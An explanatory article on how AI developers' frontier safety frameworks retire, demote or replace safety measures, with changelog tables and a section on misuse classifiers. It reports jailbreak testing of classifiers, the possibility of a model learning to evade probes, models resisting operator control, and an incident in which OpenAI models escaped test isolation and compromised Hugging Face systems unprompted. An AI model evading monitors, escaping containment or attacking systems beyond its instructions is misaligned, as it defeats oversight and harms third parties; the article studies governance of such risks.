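# How AI safety frameworks retire measures that no longer work

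## What does it mean to retire a safety measure?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and reduces severe risks from its most capable models. It consists of safety measures, which can be anything the developer relies on to do this, such as a filter on dangerous requests, a test, a threshold, or a promise. Developers revise these policies often, and a revision may add or end measures. A developer retires a measure when it deliberately ends it, with or without replacing it.

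One of the earliest measures to be retired was a safety buffer. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the company that develops the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause training before a model outgrew the protections around it. Because thorough tests take time and a model may improve between tests, Anthropic planned to test often and to make the tests trigger early. It promised a round of tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", roughly the computing power needed to reach a given ability with no improvement in training methods. The tests were meant to trigger when a model had a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the level of ability that worried the company.

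The sixfold buffer is large enough to cover the fourfold growth allowed between rounds of testing. If the worrying level is D, the tests trigger at D/6. A model just short of triggering them can grow to 4D/6, or two thirds of D, before the next round. That round then triggers with a factor of 1.5 to spare, so training can continue while the testers work. With a threefold buffer, the tests would trigger at D/3, and a model just short of triggering them could reach 4D/3, past the worrying level, before its next test.

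The weak point is the sixfold buffer, because placing a test at D/6 requires knowing how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score before anyone has built the dangerous model. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support confident predictions about a precise buffer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the figure with "informal forecasts", in which testers estimate how far scores are likely to rise before the next round, but kept the fourfold test interval. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied there on observation and rough prediction, and it judged the risk minimal because abilities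 were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

### If-then commitments and how they spread

Many of the measures in these frameworks are if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated step if a model reaches a stated level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that must add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if it finds that its model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The "if" is a capability threshold, and the "then" is a set of safeguards, meaning measures that directly lower risk. Nobody can observe a model's abilities directly, so developers need a test to tell whether it has reached the threshold. If the test misses the ability, the safeguards never come into force.

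Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and it called for security good enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined because no such system existed. It compared the exercise to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected from the start that it would revise the policy.

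Anthropic wrote a rule for retiring a test. If a test triggered before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the model. If the test proved overly conservative, with the model nowhere near the next level of risk, it would build new tests and amend the published policy before resuming training.

Anthropic drew on work by the researcher Paul Christiano and the testing group ARC Evals, now METR, for its framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic (2026). At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that they then chose those thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification. By November 2025, at least twelve companies had published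 or announced a framework, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act all build on these frameworks, so what began as a voluntary promise is now partly a legal duty. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years and lists version 3.4, of July 2026, as the current one.

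### What a developer can retire

Frameworks contain measures of quite different kinds. The examples below come from Anthropic's policies of 2023 and 2024.

| Kind of measure | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard | Directly lowers risk | Classifiers that detect attempts at catastrophic misuse |
| Test | Gives evidence of what a model can do, or of how well a safeguard holds | Software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours |
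| Capability threshold | Marks the ability at which stronger safeguards are due | Significant help with CBRN weapons for people with basic technical training |
| Risk category | Marks out a field of harm to watch | Autonomous AI research and development |
| Commitment | Binds the developer publicly, often on a condition | A pause in training if the next level's safeguards are not ready |
| Procedure | Settles who does what, and when | A quarterly report to the board on how staff are carrying out the policy |

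The kind of retirement matters because each kind weakens protection differently. Switching off a safeguard removes protection immediately. Ending a test does not, but the developer may later fail to notice that a model needs more protection. Raising a threshold keeps every safeguard but delays its use. Dropping a risk category can also remove the thresholds and tests within it, so it is potentially the largest change, even though it takes only a small edit to the framework's text.

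Developers also promise more about some risk categories than others. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes passages from OpenAI's framework that describe Tracked Categories, for which the company maintains capability thresholds, and Research Categories, for which it promises to keep working on threat models and ways to measure the capability. A risk that moved from the tracked list to the research list would still appear in the document but would no longer have a threshold to trigger any action.

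### Four ways a measure ends

The simplest way to retire a safety measure is to remove it. Anthropic's ASL-2 security standard used to include a commitment to protect against distillation attacks, in which an outsider uses a model's outputs to train a copy of it. Anthropic deleted that commitment in 2024 without replacing it.

Replacing a measure means putting another in its role. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests that the company specified in advance. Since 2024 the company has instead had to make an affirmative case that a model is far enough below each threshold. This gives it more freedom in its choice of method, but the outcome is stricter in one respect. Under the 2024 text, if the company could not make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

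Developers can also demote a measure, keeping it in the document with less force. Anthropic's 2023 policy treated early signs that a model could replicate itself autonomously as a threshold for ASL-3. The 2024 version made the same ability a "checkpoint", which prompts more testing and faster preparation but no automatic upgrade. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point out that protection against theft by state-level attackers, once one of Anthropic's own commitments, has appeared only among its recommendations to the whole industry since February 2026. Changing a verb can be enough to demote a commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks and ranked their wording from "must" and "will" down through "aim to" and "may" to "recommend". In one revision,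 a promise that red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers) "will" update a safety case became a statement that the developer "may" update it if it sees the need.

A measure can also lapse silently, when a developer leaves it in the framework but stops following it or never starts. The sixfold buffer had lapsed in one domain before anyone deleted it. A lapse is not strictly a retirement, since it can happen without anyone deciding on it, and outsiders usually learn of one only if the developer discloses it, as Anthropic did.

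Deliberate changes can be nearly as hard to see. Zhu compared the revisions with the developers' published accounts of them. Revisions that came with an account removed 31 commitments outright, and for 23 of these the account either omitted the removal or named only the general class of commitment. For example, Anthropic promised in 2024 to maintain a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards than ASL-2 provided. The list's only entry was cyber operations. Version 3.0 dropped the promise, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account.

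The least troubling reason to retire a safety measure is that the company has done what it set out to do. Anthropic retired for this reason its goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) as good as the combined efforts of its outside bug hunters. Its page of former goals, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, keeps the goal's original wording and records that the company completed it on 6 October 2026 and removed it thirteen days later.

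### Five reasons for ending one

A safety measure is ineffective when evidence shows that it does not reduce the risk its designers meant it to reduce. Suppose a developer blocks every request containing certain words related to nerve agents. To test this filter, it gives one group of testers the filtered model and an equally skilled group the unfiltered one. If both groups extract the same amount of dangerous material in the same time, the filter does nothing, and the developer can remove it without losing protection.

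Nobody had shown that Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed to prevent overshoot. The company had recognised that it could not tell whether a given test sat three, six or ten times below the threshold. The buffer was therefore unproven, but a developer that treats unproven measures as ineffective may well discard some that work.

A measure is obsolete when the threat, the models or the technology have changed so much that it is no longer useful. For example, when models did badly on quick tests of biological knowledge, their low scores were a reason to think the risk was low. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so the company could no longer make that argument, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that more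 powerful models are available by the time they finish. Safeguards can also become obsolete. In 2023 Anthropic said that a model under ASL-3 might return to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available. It ruled out the argument that a competitor's model already posed the same danger.

Sometimes the developer decides that the threat was minor. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. It reasoned that the weapons scenario behind the standard involves large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, which defeats the safeguards across the board, is more likely than theft to lead to this. It also reasoned that few employees would be capable of theft. These estimates are open to dispute, but they give no reason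 to think that controls on insiders are ineffective.

A measure that works may also be retired because it takes too much staff time. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months, as well as after each fourfold increase in effective compute. The three-month rule did catch improvements made after training, as intended. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in 2024, saying that the shorter one pushed its teams to test frequently instead of making the tests more comprehensive and improving their methods. Its latest round of tests had been three days late. The company thought the same staff time would improve safety more if used elsewhere.

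The last reason is that a developer cannot meet the commitment alone. Anthropic gave this reason for the February 2026 rewrite and supported it with two arguments. First, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. Second, it argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Critics have been somewhat suspicious of this second argument. Neither argument implies that strong security or a pause would fail if everybody adopted it.

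Only two of these reasons, ineffectiveness and obsolescence, mean that a measure no longer works. A measure may still work well when a developer retires it because it addresses a minor threat, is too expensive, or is impossible for one company to meet alone. The case for ending it then rests on a threat model, a comparison of costs, or facts about what rival companies are doing. Developers sometimes combine these reasons. Anthropic gave three reasons together for dropping prespecified tests: they might miss new risks, they might be too conservative, and the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

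The reason for retiring a measure also affects how long the retirement should last. A filter that never stopped anyone can stay retired. Anthropic dropped distillation protection from its ASL-2 standard because models under that standard had not yet reached dangerous levels of ability, but it said distillation remained a concern for more capable models.

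## What have AI developers removed from their safety policies?

Anthropic and OpenAI append a changelog to their frameworks and usually give reasons for what they change. The two changelogs record eighteen cases between October 2024 and July 2026 in which a company removed, demoted, narrowed or replaced a safety measure, not counting Anthropic's complete rewrite of its framework in February 2026. Thirteen of these come from two revisions, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind has mostly announced additions.

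### Anthropic's 2024 revision

When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it also checked how well it had followed the first version and found four shortfalls. Two were the late round of tests and the missing sixfold buffer. Anthropic had also replaced the tasks in its autonomy test with better ones without amending the policy, though an ambiguous passage may have required an amendment. Finally, some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, meaning techniques that draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

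Anthropic changed the rule in three of the four cases. It doubled the test interval, dropped the figure for the buffer, and resolved the ambiguity about changing its tests. For elicitation, it kept the expectation and started tracking the gaps. Rewriting a rule that people struggle to follow can be sensible, but the struggle isn't evidence that the rule fails to reduce risk. Anthropic came closest to such evidence on the test interval, but that evidence came from only one round. The round ran three days late, which gave its teams time to refine their elicitation, and the company considered the resulting tests better.

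Version 1.0 also set the effort testers put into elicitation at 1% of compute. Anthropic replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from potential attackers, because specific methods may go out of date as research advances. The company now has to test harder than before if it expects well-resourced attackers, but can do less if it expects amateurs.

Anthropic demoted autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint for a different reason. It explained that it had set the original threshold to have some trigger in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since concluded that a model with this ability, at the level it first considered, would not need ASL-3 safeguards, but it cited no test or study for this. In the same revision, it added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, so the policy still had a trigger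 related to autonomy. But a model that could copy itself and could not significantly advance AI development would now get a closer examination instead of stronger protection.

Anthropic also stopped listing detailed ASL-3 controls in its policy. Version 2.0 set the standard that the safeguards had to meet and let the company choose how to meet it. On the same day, Anthropic separately published "non-binding descriptions" of its plans, with four layers of protection against misuse and seventeen kinds of security control. These included approval by several people for access to model weights, and decoys containing fake weights. This arrangement lets staff replace an outdated control without asking the board to amend the policy. But it also makes compliance harder for outsiders to check, because it is much easier to establish whether a company has installed a particular control than whether its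 security is good enough against a given class of attacker.

Two further changes narrowed existing protections. Anthropic still required ASL-3 safeguards to withstand intensive red-teaming before general release, but it would accept access controls and monitoring instead for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted customers. It also dropped "scaled attacks", along with distillation, from the threats that its ASL-2 security had to resist, for the same reason.

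### Smaller edits in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, in version 2.1 of its safety policy, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each AI Safety Level by the time it had built models at the level below. Under that promise, the company would have known which abilities to test for before a model could have them. Anthropic now thought this needlessly complex, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in groups that match its levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This review is broader but happens later, and it doesn't require the company to have any particular test ready.

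Two months later, version 2.2 amended a footnote to exclude more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Its argument about weapons was that a universal jailbreak is a likelier route to catastrophe than theft. That argument did not cover models able to do the work of a junior AI researcher, which would also need ASL-3 security. For those models, Anthropic argued that the danger generally lay in sabotage by the AI system itself inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights. Anthropic has since included insiders again, but only for more capable models. It now recommends that developers of models that automate research altogether show that even malicious employees with the fullest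 access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe.

Since the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic has mostly adjusted thresholds and reporting duties. It has revised one threshold twice, the point at which AI automates so much AI research that progress speeds up dramatically. In version 3.0, Anthropic described this as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI abilities improve or only the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, of April 2026, Anthropic chose the rate of improvement, which is harder to reach because doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be roughly 81-fold.

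In version 3.4 of its safety policy, of July 2026, Anthropic ruled out a further case in which its threshold might have counted as crossed. In this case, progress would have slowed to a third of its former rate without AI tools, but the tools triple it, so it continues at the old rate. Anthropic reasons that steady progress in these circumstances is grounds for expecting more steady progress, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. A separate condition, that models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at competitive cost, would still cover the most extreme version of the case. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted report that covers it, so a narrower threshold may postpone that review.

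Version 3.4 also changed who sees Anthropic's Risk Reports, its regular assessments of the dangers its models pose. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to see the unredacted text. Anthropic now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing. Everyone else with regular clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. The number of readers matters for safety because Anthropic relies on employees who have seen the full text to object if the public version omits something important. The same revision requires Anthropic to publicly disclose the existence of each redaction. It also lets the reports describe models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add late developments at short notice.

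At least one recent edit to Anthropic's policy added oversight rather than loosening it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but it is hard to tell from the changelog whether this raised or lowered the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on this change and another on the research threshold. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, lists no version after 3.4.

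### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and first changed it in April 2025. Under the original version, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below. It could continue developing a model only if that score was high or below, a rule OpenAI (2025) restated in an update for the Paris AI summit.

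OpenAI's 2025 revision of its *Preparedness Framework* removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). According to the framework's changelog, these levels "were not operationally involved" in the work. "Medium" had been the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model, but removing it did not change the threshold, because a rule that forbids release at "high" allows the same models as a rule that permits release at "medium" or below. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, conceded that the lower levels could be called non-functional, since any decent model by then scored at least "medium" and everyone accepted the release of such models. He still regretted the loss of the scale, which had helped him compare models and think about how dangerous each level was.

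OpenAI has also made a less visible change to how it decides that its safeguards are good enough. Under the first version of its framework, testers ran the capability tests again on the model with its safeguards in place, and a low score counted in its favour. OpenAI now calls this a "flawed approach" without saying why. A likely reason is that a model trained to refuse will do badly on questions about weapons however much it knows, so its score gives little idea of whether a determined user could get round the refusals. Version 2 instead requires OpenAI to choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. It might measure how much effort red-teamers need to break through, or how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. OpenAI also "deprioritized" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming.

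OpenAI then reorganised its risk categories around five criteria. To be tracked, and so to have thresholds, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools of 2021. Its harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. Autonomous replication and the ability to carry out long tasks without human direction did not, so OpenAI moved them from a tracked category called Model Autonomy to the research list.

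Anthropic and OpenAI demoted autonomous replication within six months of each other, for different reasons. Anthropic had decided that the level of the ability it first chose was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI thought its threat models were not mature enough for a tracked category. If OpenAI was right about how little was known, Anthropic's confidence looks somewhat premature, although Anthropic was judging only an early form of the ability.

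Nuclear and radiological risk also moved to the research list. OpenAI pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. The difficulty of obtaining the material suggests that a chatbot adds little risk, but the secrecy makes the risk harder to measure without reducing it. OpenAI ended the thresholds for nuclear risk but kept some of the safeguards, continuing to build and test refusals for dangerous requests about weapons.

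Under Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not yet specified any, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online analysis. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The same day, Constantin reported that the company was rewriting its framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.

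By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, after agents in one of its cybersecurity tests compromised another company's systems. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August. Its September account describes the new safeguards in some detail but mentions no new version of the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether OpenAI wrote the Critical standard before resuming development, as version 2 calls for.

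### Where persuasion went

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because it decided that persuasion did not fit. The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions, such as standards for recording where content came from. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and through its investigations of misuse.

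Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion often calls for a response from society but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. He cited the old Critical threshold, which described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief, even one against their interests. Such a model could plausibly contribute to harm on the scale OpenAI's framework addresses, for instance by persuading laboratory staff to hand over a pathogen. OpenAI's argument is stronger for ordinary political persuasion than for the extreme case the threshold was meant to cover.

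OpenAI explained why persuasion failed the tracking criteria but not why it left persuasion off the research list. It created that list for abilities that fail the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm.

Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for much the same risk. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a capability threshold, for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. They said the threshold built on the company's research into how AI systems manipulate people. OpenAI had cited no measurements of how persuasive its own models were.

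In May 2026 OpenAI's published policies also began to cover manipulation again, when the company issued its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* supplements the Preparedness Framework and explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. It is the company's public framework for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. One of its four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. Risks too small for the Preparedness Framework can still qualify, because the threshold for severe harm is much lower: a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage.

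OpenAI has so far described no tiers of ability for manipulation, the new category, and calls its approach "exploratory". It describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It does not yet estimate how likely or severe harm from manipulation would be, and it prefers to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand. Monitoring may well be the right way to catch an influence operation, which only becomes visible in use. But without tiers, no test result can oblige OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards. The document also names nuclear risk but has no tiers for it.

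### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind added the manipulation threshold in version 3 of its framework, in September 2025. It also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and wrote fuller procedures for models that might resist their operators' control. The previous version had taken an exploratory approach to such resistance, based on signs of deceptive reasoning.

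Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 of its safety framework, in April 2026, to identify less extreme risks sooner. OpenAI did nearly the opposite when it dropped its "low" and "medium" levels. Google DeepMind evidently sees some value in marking a stage before the dangerous one, at least if reaching that stage prompts an evaluation.

Flynn and colleagues mention no removals. They do say that the company "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and sharpening a definition can narrow it. Zhu's comparison showed how incomplete developers' accounts can be, so an announcement that mentions no removals is weak evidence that a company removed nothing.

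### How many had failed?

The table lists the eighteen changes. It leaves out Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, as well as edits whose direction is unclear from the changelog, such as the new weapons threshold.

| Developer and date | Measure | How it ended | Stated reason | Evidence offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3 | Demoted to a checkpoint | This level of ability does not need ASL-3 | None |
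| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Tests every three months | Replaced by a six-month interval | Frequent tests crowded out better ones | Experience, including one late round that went better |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Tests specified in advance | Replaced by an affirmative case | Might miss new risks or be too cautious | Experience that the best tests kept changing |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Fixed figures for elicitation and the buffer | Replaced by general requirements | Methods go out of date; the science is immature | Experience that it could not predict the buffer |
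| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Detailed ASL-3 controls | Replaced by required outcomes | Room to adapt | None |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Red-teaming of ASL-3 safeguards for internal and trusted use | Replaced by access controls and monitoring | Safeguards should suit the setting | None |
| Anthropic, Oct 2024 | ASL-2 protection against distillation and scaled attacks | Removed | ASL-2 models are not yet dangerous | Its assessment of those models |
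| Anthropic, Mar 2025 | Next level's tests defined in advance | Replaced by a review of thresholds at each upgrade | Needless complexity | None |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security against sophisticated insiders | Removed | Theft by insiders adds little risk | Argument from threat models |
| Anthropic, Jul 2026 | Threshold for automated research | Narrowed | Steady progress is not self-improvement | Argument about trends |
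| Anthropic, Jul 2026 | Unredacted reports for all staff with regular clearance | Narrowed to at least 200 people | Sensitive information; a growing company | None |
| Anthropic, Jul 2026 | Reports current to publication | Narrowed to a date up to 30 days earlier | Late additions at short notice | None |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | "Low" and "medium" levels | Removed | Played no part in the work | Experience, without details |
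| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Nuclear and radiological thresholds | Demoted to research | Physical barriers; classified knowledge | Argument |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Persuasion | Removed, left to other policies | Not severe enough; needs a response from society | Argument from its definition of severe harm |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Autonomous replication and long-range autonomy | Demoted to research | Immature threat models | None |
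| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Capability tests repeated with safeguards on | Replaced by tests of each safeguard | "Flawed" | None |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | Safety drills | Demoted | Continuous red-teaming is more durable | None |

In all eighteen cases, the company published no evidence that the measure had failed to reduce the risk it targeted. OpenAI came closest when it called its repeated capability tests flawed, but it did not report, for example, that red-teamers had got dangerous help from a model that scored "medium" with its safeguards on. Companies based four of the changes on their experience using the measure, and most of that experience concerned how workable the measure was. For the rest, they relied on argument or an assessment of current models, or gave no basis in the changelog.

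This does not show that the changes were mistakes. Developers can run a controlled test of a filter, but it is hard to imagine an experiment that would prove a three-month test interval useless. Publishing some results would also help attackers, especially results about security. Still, a developer can produce good evidence when it tries. Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming with its outside bug hunters on its biological weapons classifiers, using bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026, to show that the automated red-teaming had matched them. It did so to retire a goal it had met. Neither company has described a comparable test for a measure it was abandoning.

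### Who has to approve a change

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review does not assess whether the procedures, or the changes to them, were wise.

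OpenAI gives its management more control over changes to its Preparedness Framework. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides. That person also appoints the group's members and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year. Version 2 includes a changelog, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing one with the next version.

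OpenAI has stricter rules for updating its newer document, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. It must present material updates to its board's safety committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, and must publish the changes and its justifications within 30 days. These rules apply only to that document, so they would not require OpenAI to explain why if it dropped another category from the Preparedness Framework alone.

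None of these procedures requires a company to show that a measure has failed, or that risk will stay the same without it. The companies do apply similar tests to some other changes. When Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it commits to maintain the safeguard or report that it has changed, and to try hard to ensure that no lasting change significantly increases the risk. It also says it will try not to weaken the goals on its safety roadmap merely because it cannot meet them.

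OpenAI allows itself to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguard would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI sets no such list of conditions for deleting a whole risk category.

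Publication rules help only if the published account is complete, and Anthropic's updates page and the changelog inside its policy do not always match. On the updates page, Anthropic summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new promise to reconsider its thresholds, but the older promise this replaced appears only in the changelog. For version 3.1, Anthropic said on the page that neither of its two clarifications significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

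Anthropic links to a redline, a copy of the text with every change marked, for version 2.2 of its safety policy and for each version since 3.1. Anthropic lists none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, so readers who want to find everything those revisions removed have to compare the texts, as Zhu did.

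## How do developers replace safeguards that stop working?

A developer can replace a filter or a security barrier without changing its framework, so framework changelogs are a poor record of the safeguards in use. Developers often have better evidence about whether a safeguard works than about whether the wording of a policy does. Staff can test a filter by attacking it or by counting the harmless requests it blocks, and occasionally a model breaks through a barrier, which makes the failure obvious.

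### What the rules require

OpenAI first works out how a model could plausibly cause severe harm in a planned release, then chooses safeguards against each route to harm and tests whether they meet the levels it has set. Staff record the results in a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any notable limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient.

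OpenAI has a much shorter rule for safeguards already in use. If it finds "reasonable evidence" that they are not working as expected, it promises to validate the information and review whether they are still sufficient. It does not define reasonable evidence, set a deadline, or specify what happens to the model in the meantime. These gaps matter because OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards with little new stress-testing, so a filter that did well against one year's attackers may still be in use the next year.

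Anthropic promises a minimum level of protection for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It will keep classifiers on these models at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which filter what users send and what the model answers. The details may change as long as the protection doesn't get weaker. This is close to a rule for retirement, since Anthropic can drop any particular filter once it has a replacement at least as strong.

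Anthropic reports such changes in its Risk Reports, which come out every three to six months. Each report must cover noteworthy changes since the last one, including temporary ones, and explain how they affect the overall level of risk. If Anthropic makes a change just after a report's cut-off, the public might not learn of it for about seven months, counting the 30-day allowance.

### Anthropic's classifiers

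Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples of harmful and acceptable content. A language model generates the examples from a written set of rules, the constitution, which defines both kinds. If a new danger comes to light, staff can add to the rules and retrain the filters.

An early prototype resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on a lighter version, which added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

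A year later Anthropic described a design that needs less computing. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, compares it with a similar one from Google DeepMind. In both, small detectors called probes read a model's internal activity while it works and pass suspicious cases to a larger classifier, itself a language model. Anthropic also began to judge each answer together with the question, because filters that looked at answers alone had missed some harmful exchanges. It reported refusals at 0.05% of ordinary traffic. The design used about a fortieth of the computing that a full-size classifier would need to read every exchange.

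Most of the saving comes from using the expensive classifier rarely. Suppose it adds 25% to the cost of an exchange, while a probe adds 0.1%. If the probe flags 2% of exchanges for the classifier, the average extra cost is 0.1% plus 2% of 25%, or 0.6%. False alarms from the probe are tolerable because they only trigger a second check. Misses are more serious because the larger classifier never checks the exchanges that the probe doesn't flag.

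Comparing the robustness of two filters is harder than comparing their costs. Anthropic tests its filters largely by having people try to break them, and looks at how long they spend and whether they find a universal jailbreak. But attackers now have better tools than they had in early 2025, so two filters that do equally well in tests a year apart may not be equally strong. To check its promise strictly, Anthropic would have to keep the first classifiers available and have the same attackers test both versions.

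Even that check would show only that the new filter was no weaker than the old one. As attackers improve, the old filter's level of robustness may no longer be enough. Anthropic expects its protections to remain adequate but says it "cannot make guarantees" while attackers keep adapting.

Google DeepMind's probes read only the user's input, and the company tried them on the harder problem of cyberattacks. Both companies settled on the same basic design, which suggests that the savings are real. Both systems guard against people who misuse a model, but neither addresses the possibility that a model might learn during training to evade the probes.

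### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had to replace safeguards because its own models escaped their isolated environment during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026 and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

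After models got past the isolation meant to contain them, OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

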